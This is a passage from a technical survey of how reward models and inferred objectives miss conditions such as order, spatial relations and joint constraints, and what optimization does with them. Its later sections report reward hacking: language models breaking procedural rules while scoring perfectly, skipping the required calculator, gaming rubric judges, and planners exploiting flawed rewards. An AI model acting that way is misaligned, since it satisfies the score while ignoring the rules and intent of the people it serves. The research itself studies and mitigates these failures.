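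Descriptions also leave more unspecified than code does. GPT-5 wrote complete postconditions in 29% of attempts when it had only the code and 18% when it had only the description.

As Huang and colleagues point out, these studies measure a specification's completeness against the program, not against what its user intended. A specification that needlessly requires the first position of an item can therefore still count as complete.

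Daikon, the other older tool that Misu and colleagues tested, comes closer to learning from demonstrations because it infers conditions from recorded runs of a program. For a program that computes absolute values, a typical condition was that if the input is one of three recorded numbers, the output is one of three recorded results. This allows any of the three results for each recorded input, and any output at all for other inputs. About 46% of Daikon's accepted specifications allowed every right output in the tests but rejected less than a quarter of the wrong ones. But Daikon can only fill in fixed templates, so a learner with a richer language might do better from the same runs.

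Recorded runs may also fail to show whether an order matters. One program in Zhang and Zhai's benchmark returns the points closest to a given location. A mutant returned the right points in a different order, and the project's own test rejected it. Zhang and Zhai judged the order irrelevant and removed the mutant. In the odd-numbers program, however, a change of order was a real fault. Both programs return lists, which have an order whether or not the user cares about it.

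## Order, relations and joint requirements in preference-trained reward models

Reward models learn from people's choices between outputs. A choice between two lists can show whether a person cares about the order of the items. Whether the model learns a condition such as order depends on which outputs people compared and how else those outputs differed.

### What a comparison can teach

Most reward models use the formula σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) for the probability that people choose answer A over answer B. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952.

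Training minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over all pairs (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both cancels out.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features. Each training step then changes a feature's weight in proportion to the sum, over all pairs, of

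(1 − p) × (feature in the chosen output − feature in the rejected output)

where p is the probability that the model already assigns to the choice people made. If both outputs meet a condition, the second factor is zero and the pair has no effect on that condition's weight. If other features already predict the choice, the first factor is close to zero and the effect is small.

Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of video clips. In 980 pairs, either both clips show events in the right order or neither does, and people choose the better-looking clip 882 times, or 90%. In the other 20 pairs, only one clip shows events in the right order, and people always choose it. But in 18 of those 20, that clip also looks better.

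A model that scores only looks predicts 900 of the 1,000 choices. A model that also scores order, and gives it priority over looks, predicts 902. Either accuracy would have a sampling error of about one percentage point on another 1,000 pairs, so a developer comparing them would hardly notice the 0.2-point improvement.

The sum above also shows how hard the data push the model to learn about order. The table gives the push on order's weight once the model has fitted looks but not yet order:

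| In the 20 pairs where order differs, the clip in the right order | Push on the weight for order |
| --- | --- |
| looks as good as the other clip every time | 20 × 0.5 = 10 |
| looks better 18 times and worse twice | 18 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.6 |
| looks better every time | 20 × 0.098 ≈ 2.0 |

In the middle row, two pairs count for as much as the other 18 together. If people had chosen by appearance in those two, the push would fall to 1.6.

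A program with only these two features would still learn a large weight on order, because people chose the right order every time. A neural network may have no feature for order and would then have to learn one from 20 pairs. It already predicts 18 of them well, and it could memorize the other two instead of learning the feature.

### Video clips with rearranged segments

IsoVRBench, the benchmark with the rearranged video clips, tests order separately from looks. It contains 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of eight changes to a generated clip. Five of the changes target one property and keep the same generator. The other three use a weaker generator, which can change many things at once. Li and colleagues tested nine video reward models and two general vision-language models, which they prompted to act as judges. The table shows how often each scored the original clip higher, counting ties as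 errors:

| Change to the clip | Best reward model | Median reward model | GPT-4.1 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six segments rearranged | 60.8% | 47.7% | 58.9% | 100% |
| A few frames held, so motion stutters | 71.6% | 39.8% | 64.7% | 93% |
| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | 84.7% | 56.8% | 57.5% | 100% |
| One detail of the prompt changed | 78.9% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 98% |
| 8 refinement passes instead of 50 | 80.5% | 76.8% | 77.1% | 84% |
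| Weaker generator, same first frame | 76.3% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 98% |
| Weaker generator | 89.6% | 82.4% | 85.5% | 98% |
| Weakest generator | 81.6% | 72.9% | 76.0% | 100% |

Six of the nine reward models were at or below chance on rearranged segments. The other general judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 57.1%.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the change. Excluding ties, the accuracy of eight of the nine reward models fell by 7 to 14 points with 16 refinement passes instead of 8. The gap between the rows for rearranged segments and refinement passes could therefore be partly due to the size of the changes. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people found the rearranged segments easier to spot, while the reward models were less accurate on them.

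Ties explain the lowest scores, because a tie fails the minimal-pair test even though it doesn't favour the wrong order. The reward model LiFT gives 40% of clips exactly the same score and ties on 61% of all pairs. Leaving out ties raises its accuracy on rearranged segments from 11.9% to 43.0%, and VisionReward's from 27.7% to 47.4%. Without ties, four of the nine models are still below 50%, and the best, VideoReward, scores 61.0%.

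PickScore, one of the nine, scores each frame separately. Like the robot rewards that match frames, it cannot respond to order, so its 45.0% probably reflects which frames it happened to sample. The progress scores in *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) have a similar limit, because they rate a robot's progress from its current frame and learn from labels based on when each frame occurred.

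#### More frames and other benchmarks

To test whether the models missed the order because they received too few frames, Li and colleagues varied the number from 4 to 48, as far as each model allowed. Going from four frames to the maximum raised accuracy on rearranged segments by an average of only 1.5 points. VideoReward improved by 16.9 points to 66.1%, the highest score any model reached, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each dropped by more than six points.

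Scores on five existing benchmarks did not predict this weakness either. Their rank correlations with accuracy on rearranged segments ranged from −0.15 to 0.37. With only nine models, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate link could still exist. But the two models that led two of the video benchmarks scored only 53.1% and 48.5% on rearranged segments, excluding ties.

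These benchmarks mostly compare clips from different generators, and some generators are much better than others. Li and colleagues built a predictor that uses only the names of the two generators and always picks the clip from the one that usually wins. It matched 74.1% of people's choices on GenAI-Bench, where VideoReward matched 69.9%. On two other benchmarks it matched 77.4% and 78.2%.

Training data with the same pattern would give a reward model little reason to learn about order, and could teach it to favour certain generators. VideoReward may have learned such a preference. On one benchmark, it overrated both generators that appeared in its training data and underrated both that didn't, compared with people's choices. With four generators, this result would arise by chance one time in eight. If it isn't due to chance, the same data caused VideoReward to reward a spurious condition,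 the choice of generator, as well as to miss the intended condition of order.

#### Training on the constructed pairs

Li and colleagues then trained two reward models on 160,000 pairs made with the same eight changes but from different prompts. One started from Qwen2-VL-2B, the vision-language model on which VideoReward is built, and used no human preferences; the other started from VideoReward. Both scored at least 99% on six of the eight changes and improved greatly on rearranged segments.

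The researchers next trained a video generator against each reward model. They evaluated it with VBench-2.0, a benchmark whose 18 scores include one for showing motions in the right order, and asked people to choose between clips from the three trained generators:

| Reward model | Accuracy on rearranged segments | Generator's average on VBench-2.0 | Generator's score for motion order | How often people chose its clips |
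| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (generator before this training) | – | 47.3 | 19.9 | – |
| VideoReward | 60.8% | 49.0 | 17.1 | 43.3% |
| Trained on constructed pairs only | 84.9% | 49.8 | 17.7 | 55.4% |
| VideoReward, then constructed pairs | 89.5% | 51.5 | 13.8 | 51.2% |

People preferred the generators trained with the new reward models, but neither generator got better at motion order. The reward model that was best at detecting rearranged segments produced the generator with the lowest motion-order score. That score comes from 181 videos, so the six-point drop could be chance.

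A reward model trained on these pairs may have learned to detect visible jumps rather than order, because rearranging segments usually leaves jumps where they meet. A generator that produces smooth video gains nothing from avoiding such jumps. The original clip is also preferred in every pair, whatever the prompt says. To learn to follow a requested order, such as "she sits down, then opens the letter", a reward model would need pairs in which the preference between the same two clips reverses when the prompt reverses the order.

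### Left and right in generated images

Tests of image reward models vary the requested relation. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts with several objects, then altered one or more of the relations, for example by moving an object from left to right. The same image generator produced images for both versions, and people checked the results. Given the original prompt, a reward model had to score the matching image higher than the image from the altered prompt.

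Three widely used reward models scored between 46% and 51% on 365 such pairs, where chance is 50%. Three others scored between 60% and 65%. All six scored 4 to 9 points higher when the images differed in two or three relations instead of one. GPT-5 scored 89% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, so vision-language models from 2025 could already recognize most of these relations.

A later benchmark, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Getting Space Right*, makes it possible to compare relations with simpler conditions in the same model. It has 5,572 image pairs in 13 categories, including whether an object is present at all and where objects are in the picture:

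| Model | Object present | Position in the picture | Depth | All categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | 86.4% | 50.6% | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| HPSv2 | 94.0% | 46.8% | 67.6% | 83.1% |
| UnifiedReward | 91.4% | 57.0% | 63.9% | 85.7% |
| SpatialScore (Tang and colleagues) | 98.4% | 86.1% | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5% in position and 98.9% for presence | see left | 91.7% | 96.7% |

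In the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognizes position almost as reliably as presence. The first three models, all trained on general human preferences, usually detect a missing object but do little better than chance on position. The overall scores hide this because position makes up a small part of the benchmark. The percentages imply only about 79 position pairs, so each position score could be off by about ten points, but a gap of 30 or 40 points is too large to be due to chance.

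The weakness varies by relation. HPSv2 scored 78.3% on the category for how objects touch or contain each other, which is closer to its results for single objects. Some of these results may be slightly too high, because where the generator produced several correct images, Tan and colleagues kept the highest-scoring one, so the correct image may also have looked better.

Reward models built to check relations can avoid dropping them. *SpatialReward* (2026) reports that such a model judged spatial correctness better than existing reward models without reducing overall image quality.

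### Text answers with several constraints

Testing a text reward model fairly involves the same difficulty as the video benchmarks. If a strong language model breaks an instruction and a weak one follows it, it isn't clear which answer should score higher. Malik and colleagues therefore take all the answers to a prompt from the same language model in their test of precise instructions. Each of the 160 prompts includes a constraint that a program can check, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. One answer meets the constraint and three do not, and the reward model has to score the one that meets it highest.

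The researchers also checked by hand that meeting the constraint hadn't made the answer worse, and left out constraints that usually would. Using one language model per prompt also avoids a possible bias, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they are built on.

In the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2 had the best score on precise instructions, 66.3%, where chance is 25%. It scored 98.4% at recognizing answers that stayed on topic and 96.7% on safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 61.9% on precise instructions, and many of the other leading models scored between 35% and 50%.

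Choosing from four answers is harder than choosing from two. If scores for good and bad answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, 66.3% accuracy with four answers corresponds to about 83% with two, and 41.9% to about 66%. Text reward models therefore appear to account for these constraints more often than video reward models detect rearranged segments, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

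Malik and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same preferences. The larger model was better at judging facts (81.3% against 74.3%) but not at precise instructions (41.9% against 44.4%).

#### Ranking answers by the constraints they meet

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses 842 instructions with about five constraints each on average. It takes all the answers to an instruction from one language model. It compares two answers only if the better one meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more, so no one has to decide which constraint matters most.

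They measure the agreement between a model's ranking and the correct one by Kendall's correlation. Without ties, a correlation of τ means that the model puts (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs in the right order:

| Judge | Kendall's correlation | Approximate share of pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.755 | 88% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 70% |
| Best dedicated reward model | below 0.2 | below 60% |

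Some of the instructions require several tasks to be done in order, which is the closest these text tests come to an ordering condition. Wen and colleagues found that judges did worse as instructions contained more constraints or combined them in more complex ways. This is consistent with reward models losing ordering conditions, but it doesn't separate the effect of order from that of complexity.

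Scoring each constraint separately seems to help. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on 50 instructions, each with five constraints and five answers that met one to five of them. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula reached a correlation of 0.488. A model that estimated whether the answer met each constraint and averaged the results reached 0.612. QwQ-32B, a language model prompted to judge each constraint, reached 0.732 but took about 100 times as long.

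Ren and colleagues built training data by adding constraints to an instruction one at a time. For each constraint, they used an answer written just before it was added as an example of breaking it, and one written after as an example of meeting it. The two answers come close to differing only in whether they meet that constraint.

Neither of these tests checks whether a reward model treats the constraints as a joint requirement. An objective that counted the constraints an answer met would rank every answer correctly, while still letting an answer make up for missing one constraint by meeting another. To teach or test a strict "and", the data would also have to show that people see no difference between an answer that meets two of five constraints and one that meets three. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent this as a 50% chance of choosing either answer, but only if the data include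 such pairs and people's choices are evenly split.

Scoring constraints can also cause the opposite omission. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) warn in *LIFT* that rewarding only simple, checkable constraints may push a model away from the main task.

### Labels, data or perception

A reward model can miss a condition because the people or programs that labelled its training pairs ignored it, because the condition never varied independently in those pairs, or because the underlying model cannot detect it. Any of these can produce the same low score, but each has a different remedy.

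**Labels that ignore the condition.** A developer can check whether labellers ignore the condition by giving them minimal pairs, which differ only in that condition. People passed such a test on rearranged clips when Li and colleagues asked them specifically about motion, but the same people might judge by appearance in an ordinary comparison between two very different clips.

For text, language models often supply the labels. One collection that Malik and colleagues used contains 270,000 preferences judged by GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues measured how well judges detect broken constraints with an F1 score, which is 1 only if a judge finds every broken constraint and raises no false alarms. GPT-5.1 scored 0.61, Gemini-3-Pro 0.68 and people 0.74. Xu and colleagues found that replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points. More labels from a judge that misses a constraint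 would not train a reward model to detect it.

A reward model may miss a condition because that condition never varies alone in its training data. Training the same underlying model on pairs that isolate the condition tests this explanation. The reward model that Li and colleagues trained without human preferences has the same design and size as VideoReward, but it scored 84.9% on rearranged segments, compared with VideoReward's 60.8%. Even if that model learned to detect jumps rather than order, VideoReward had not learned from its own training to use that cue reliably.

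Tang and colleagues provide similar evidence for relations. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 80,000 pairs that differed in spatial relations, which raised its accuracy on the test pairs from 60.2% to 95.8%. UnifiedReward, built on a model from the same family but trained on general preferences, scored 60.5%. The test pairs were made in the same way as the training pairs, which favours the specialized model. However, the specialized model also scored 86.1% on position in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, far above the general reward models.

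A reward model may miss temporal order because the model it is built on can't detect it. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, 2026) tested video-language models on the same frames in the right order and shuffled. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the 95% interval for the advantage of the right order included zero. Before any extra training, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37.1% of 105 questions correctly with ordered frames and 40.0% with shuffled ones. This is weak evidence that the models can't detect order, because some questions don't depend on it and objects in shuffled frames can still reveal what happened first. But it suggests that a reward model built on one of them may start without a useful feature for order.

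Giving a model better measurements without changing its training tests perception more directly. Tan and colleagues connected Qwen3-VL-8B to tools that locate objects and estimate depth, which raised its accuracy on position from 48.1% to 79.7% before any further training. Training it on 4,389 preference pairs then added only 1.3 points, so most of this model's problem was finding out where the objects were.

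But Tang and colleagues' specialized model did slightly better on the same category without tools, after training on many more pairs. A model that fails to detect a relation may therefore be able to learn it from enough suitable examples. PickScore, however, can't learn the order of frames from any training data, because it scores each frame separately.

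## What optimization does with a missing condition

An objective can lack a condition for a long time without anyone noticing, because a robot that copies its demonstrators usually meets the condition anyway. Suppose a robot should put the large plate on the table before the small one, but its objective only gives one point for each piece on the table and subtracts 0.1 points per second. The plates go side by side and the small one is nearer, so placing it first saves two seconds, or 0.2 points. People still place the large plate first 99% of the time, so a robot that copies them gets the order wrong in only 1% of its attempts.

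Developers often train a system on a learned objective while penalizing departures from a starting behaviour, called the reference policy. The usual penalty is the KL divergence from that policy multiplied by a weight β. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, shows that after full training the odds of any two outputs are

odds after training = odds under the reference policy × exp(reward difference / β)

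A smaller β means stronger optimization. The table applies the formula to the plates, and to two other layouts in which the wrong order saves no time or takes longer. It shows how often the robot puts the small plate down first:

| β | Wrong order saves 2 seconds | No difference | Wrong order takes 2 seconds longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 1% | 0.02% |
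| 0.02 | 99.6% | 1% | under 0.001% |

Omitting the rule does harm only where breaking it saves time, and even there it does almost none until optimization is fairly strong. Demonstrations with fewer errors delay the harm but don't prevent it. With a 1% error rate in the demonstrations, the wrong order becomes as common as the right one when β falls to about 0.044. With an error rate of one in a million, that happens at about 0.014.

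### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about objectives that omit something a person values. They describe the world by L numerical attributes. The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state s is possible only if it meets a resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of the resource. Each attribute has a minimum value.

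The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. It then moves the world through possible states until the proxy reaches its maximum.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

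The main theorem concerns how bad this gets. It assumes that, for any utility level u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for every u, however low, and every incomplete proxy, optimization eventually leaves the person with no more than u, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. (The converse also holds, so the assumption can't be weakened.)

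The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. Because the floor is low, the robot can again lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resource to raise the proxy score. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so the states with the highest proxy scores must be worth less than u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values and floors of zero, optimization might go like this:

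| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement start low and can be raised with little loss of diversity or well-being. Past the midpoint, each further gain is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to achieve it.

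#### Where order and relations don't fit

According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers doubted how far the paper's theorem applies to current real-world settings. Three of the theorem's assumptions can fail for ordering and relational conditions.

The most important assumption is that every attribute uses some of the shared resource. If placing the large plate first uses none of it, breaking that rule frees nothing to use for the proxy, and the argument doesn't apply.

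The theorem also requires that the features missing from the objective can fall to very low values. An order is either right or wrong, so the person loses at most what the right order was worth to them. That loss may be trivial for plates and terrible when someone uses an instrument before sterilizing it, but it isn't unlimited.

In the model, each attribute can vary separately, but "the fork is left of the plate" depends on the positions of both objects. A reward for putting each piece on its own target spot preserves this relation without including it explicitly. The relation can be lost when the reward allows several spots and some of those that break the relation are quicker to reach.

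Conjunctive requirements also break an assumption, but they make the result worse. If utility is the minimum of several scores, raising one that isn't the lowest changes nothing, so utility no longer rises with every attribute. The argument that omitted attributes end at their floors still applies, because it doesn't use the person's utility. If the omitted attribute is one part of a joint requirement, it falls to its floor and the whole requirement fails, however well the robot does on the rest.

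### Pushed against or left to chance

Optimization favors breaking a missing condition when doing so increases the reward, as with the small plate that lies nearer. When breaking the condition doesn't affect the reward, as with two plates that are equally easy to reach, the order depends on the robot's initial behavior and on random drift during training.

A learner that infers rules from what demonstrators give up has the most trouble with rules that take no extra effort to follow. This weakness is partly offset because breaking those rules doesn't improve the objective. The danger is a rule that took no extra effort during the demonstrations but does later. If the large plate was always nearer when people laid the table, the learner probably misses the rule that the large plate goes down first, and nobody finds out until the robot works in a kitchen where the small plate is nearer.

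Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tested rules about order, such as checking a precondition before acting or reading something before changing it, in simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. Following these rules takes extra steps and doesn't affect whether the task counts as solved. Language models trained only on the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. When Li and Shi also penalized each violation and rewarded each compliant step, the share of episodes without a violation rose from near zero to almost 100%, without lowering the success rate. Since that share started near zero, training on the outcome probably failed to teach the models to follow the rules, rather than destroying a habit they already had.

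In a second benchmark, TerminalBench, the penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Those violations were destructive commands rather than steps out of order, and the model rarely solved the tasks with either kind of training.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) shows how often a model can break rules and still earn a perfect outcome score, even without such training. Of 58 customer-service conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, earned a perfect score for the final result, it broke at least one procedural rule in 48 (83%). In 11 instances, it did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. The model predates the benchmark, so its developers can't have trained it on this score.

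Sometimes training fails to teach the order of steps even though the objective depends on it. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent had to read an access file and request access before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, so no attempt earned a reward, and every method based on reward alone stayed at zero success. One demonstration was enough for the model to succeed on every new case.

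### Small errors in inferred rewards

Optimization can also magnify errors that aren't omissions. IRL needs a model of how people turn preferences into actions, such as one in which people choose better actions more often. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong the inferred reward can be if that model is slightly wrong. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite, with unrelated rewards about 0.5 apart.

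In the standard models in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, two rewards with almost opposite rankings can provably produce almost identical behaviour. Someone who places the large plate first 50.5% of the time appears to have a slight preference for that order. If a one-percentage-point measurement error puts the figure at 49.5%, the inferred preference reverses.

A wrong discount factor can be just as harmful, however small the error. For example, a reward might include a bonus of 900 for putting the small plate down and a penalty of 100 for every step after that, forever. With a discount factor of 0.90, the two cancel and don't affect behaviour. At 0.91, putting the plate down loses 111 points, so a robot would delay it. At 0.89, it gains 91 points, so a robot would hurry. A learner that assumes 0.90 can't tell from anyone's behaviour whether the reward contains these terms.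 Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions change the environment. But the learner can be completely wrong about how consistently people choose the better action without causing this harm, because that error changes only the scale of the reward.

These are worst cases. A learner that prefers simple or small rewards probably wouldn't choose a bonus of 900 that cancels itself out, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problem. The theorems also don't establish which direction the errors go, so they aren't evidence that IRL drops conditions more often than it adds them.

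### A drawer that stayed shut

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured the effect of increasing how strongly a robot optimizes a reward learned from human choices. One of them compared 300 pairs of clips of a simulated arm opening a drawer, without knowing which clip had earned more true reward. The reward model trained on these comparisons predicted 97% of the choices held out from training.

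The robot started from a policy that copied demonstrations. At each step, a planner made 256 noisy variations of the robot's next 20 actions, scored them with the reward model, and averaged them with weights proportional to exp(score/λ). A smaller λ puts more weight on the highest-scoring plans.

| How the robot acts | True return | Runs in which the drawer opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the demonstrations | 898 | 10 of 10 |
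| Averages all plans equally | 852 | 10 of 10 |
| Gentle search on the learned reward (λ = 3) | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard search on the learned reward (λ = 0.01) | 216 | 0 of 20 |
| Hard search on the true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |

In one recorded run, the arm made a pulling movement about 10 cm short of the handle. This looks like a missing relational condition, that the hand must hold the handle when it pulls, but Bakshi and Bose didn't test the reward model on pairs that differed only in contact. Because the model's estimate of the reward fell along with the true return, they suspect instead that the planner kept choosing plans that looked good but failed when it replanned.

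Bakshi and Bose's controls suggest that the missing information was in the 55 pairs that the person couldn't rank. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the pairs the person could rank, also ordered by true return, it never opened the drawer. So a person's labels can be correct in every clear case and still leave out fine distinctions that a planner needs.

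### Answers trained on checklists

Language models trained on rubrics provide more direct evidence, because researchers can read what the scoring includes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. One language model judged whether answers met the rubric's criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked its verdicts afterwards.

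With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In 32.9% of the wrongly credited criteria across all runs, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that had only one. In practice, the reward therefore omitted part of the written requirement. The share of errors of this kind hardly changed during training, so the model wasn't shifting toward this weakness in particular. It's also unclear whether two-part criteria were wrongly credited more often than others, because the share of all criteria that had two parts isn't known.

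The stronger judge didn't correct for what the rubric left out. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when it graded with the rubric, but the same models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and under 9% covered correctness or things an answer should avoid.

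This resembles the recommendation example. Each added item makes an answer more complete but less concise, and only completeness earned much reward. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link as a correlation because they didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria.

Optimization makes a model more likely to meet a requirement that the scoring does include. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a programming task with 137 tests. The untrained model put two methods in the wrong place and failed the 16 tests that called them. After training on tasks in which every requirement had its own tests, the model passed all 137. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for passing every hidden test also wrote its own tests more often, in 32.6% of attempts on one benchmark, up from 14.3%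 before training.

### Holding optimization back

If stronger optimization breaks missing conditions, one remedy is to optimize less. The KL penalty does this by keeping the system close to the reference policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that this closeness limits only how much the probability of bad behaviour can change. By a standard inequality, a KL divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points. This limit helps if the reference policy rarely breaks the condition, as with the plates, but not if it nearly always does, as in Li and Shi's tasks.

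The penalty also limits improvements. Suppose that in 1% of attempts, people use a harmless method that saves two seconds. By the same formula as for the plates, the robot would use this method in only 6.9% of attempts at β = 0.1. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the general point that staying close to a weak reference policy limits performance, while loosening the penalty lets the system exploit the reward's faults.

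*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found no good compromise in its medical experiment, since a penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness also returned coverage and answer length almost to their starting values. Training a model to imitate example answers, with no reward, worked better. It raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3 and coverage by about nine points, but lowered the model's score on a separate test of medical knowledge by 5.7 points. Good example answers also aren't always available.

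*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that the path a policy takes during training matters, as well as how far it moves. Resetting the penalty several times to measure distance from the current policy should, in theory, be equivalent to using a weaker penalty throughout, but in practice it achieved a higher true reward.

#### Stopping early

The recommendation example would turn out well if someone stopped optimizing at the midpoint, but the proxy keeps rising and doesn't show when that point has passed. In the medical experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps, so a developer would have had to stop training almost immediately.

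Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. When that gap stops shrinking, training has stopped helping. In their runs, this happened within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. But the panel graded with the rubric. With the stronger judge, the signal kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The signal can detect that a judge is misreading the rubric, but not that the rubric leaves something out.

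#### Searching only as far as the reward is reliable

Bakshi and Bose set the strength of the search by testing the reward model on the planner's own proposals. They order 100 pairs of proposals by true return and count how often the reward model gives the same order. The less often it does, the closer the planner stays to a plain average of its proposals. For the reward learned from human choices, this rule turned the search off completely. The drawer opened in all 50 runs. This was safe, but the return of 852 was lower than the 898 from copying the demonstrations and well below the 1,090 possible with the true reward. On another task, where searching hard was already helping, the rule lost some of the gain.

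A real robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the pairs. When the person who labelled the training clips did this, the rule relied too heavily on the reward model and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the drawer opened in all 10. Someone who overlooked a distinction while labelling is likely to overlook it again when checking.

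Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two other limits. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its present level, optimizing a suitable proxy can no longer make the person worse off, but the designer must know enough about those attributes to hold them constant. Alternatively, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. This guarantees improvement only if the robot changes the world slowly and wastes nothing. Without those assumptions, the safest choice in their model is to switch the robot off immediately.

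Collecting new labels can preserve more performance than restraining optimization. Bakshi and Bose had a program choose between clips in 500 comparisons, half of which used clips of what the planner did. Hard search then achieved a return of 834, compared with 504 when all the comparisons came from earlier recordings. When the planner also penalized plans on which five reward models disagreed, the return rose to 975, higher than that of the policy it had started from.

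## Finding a missing condition before optimization

Looking for a missing condition before training involves finding out both what the person wants and whether the learned objective enforces it. Asking about disputed cases and examining how features vary across demonstrations help with the first task, while minimal pairs and mutants help with the second.

| Check | What it needs | What it misses |
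| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring minimal pairs | A named condition and two traces that differ only in that condition | Conditions nobody named, and conditions that something else outweighs |
| Testing with mutants | A correct trace, a list of small changes to make to it, and a person to judge the changes that don't lower the score | Conditions that none of the listed changes breaks |
| Asking where hypotheses disagree | A pool of candidate rules and a person to answer | Conditions that no candidate contains |
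| Looking at variation across demonstrations | Several demonstrations and a list of features | Features not on the list, and features that had no chance to vary |

### Asking where hypotheses disagree

Suppose everyone in the recordings puts the plate down before the bowl. Every recording then fits both "the plate goes before the bowl" and "any order will do", and so would another recording with the plate first. The two rules differ only on traces where the bowl goes first, so the learner shows the person one of those and asks whether it is acceptable. The answer shows whether the plate has to go first.

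Each recording doubles the odds in favour of the ordering rule, so a learner that starts at 20 to 1 against the rule is still at 2.5 to 1 against it after three recordings. If people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, one "no" multiplies the odds by 19, bringing them to 7.6 to 1 in favour. A "no" from a second person raises them to 144 to 1.

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, built a synthesizer around questions of this kind. The user supplies a library of operations, such as addition and bitwise "and", and can give the right output for any input. The synthesizer then works in a loop:

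1. It asks for the right output on one arbitrary input.
2. A constraint solver looks for a program, built from the library, that fits every answer so far.
3. The solver looks for a second program that also fits, together with an input on which the two programs give different outputs.
4. The synthesizer asks for the right output on that input and returns to step 2.
5. When no such second program exists, it stops.

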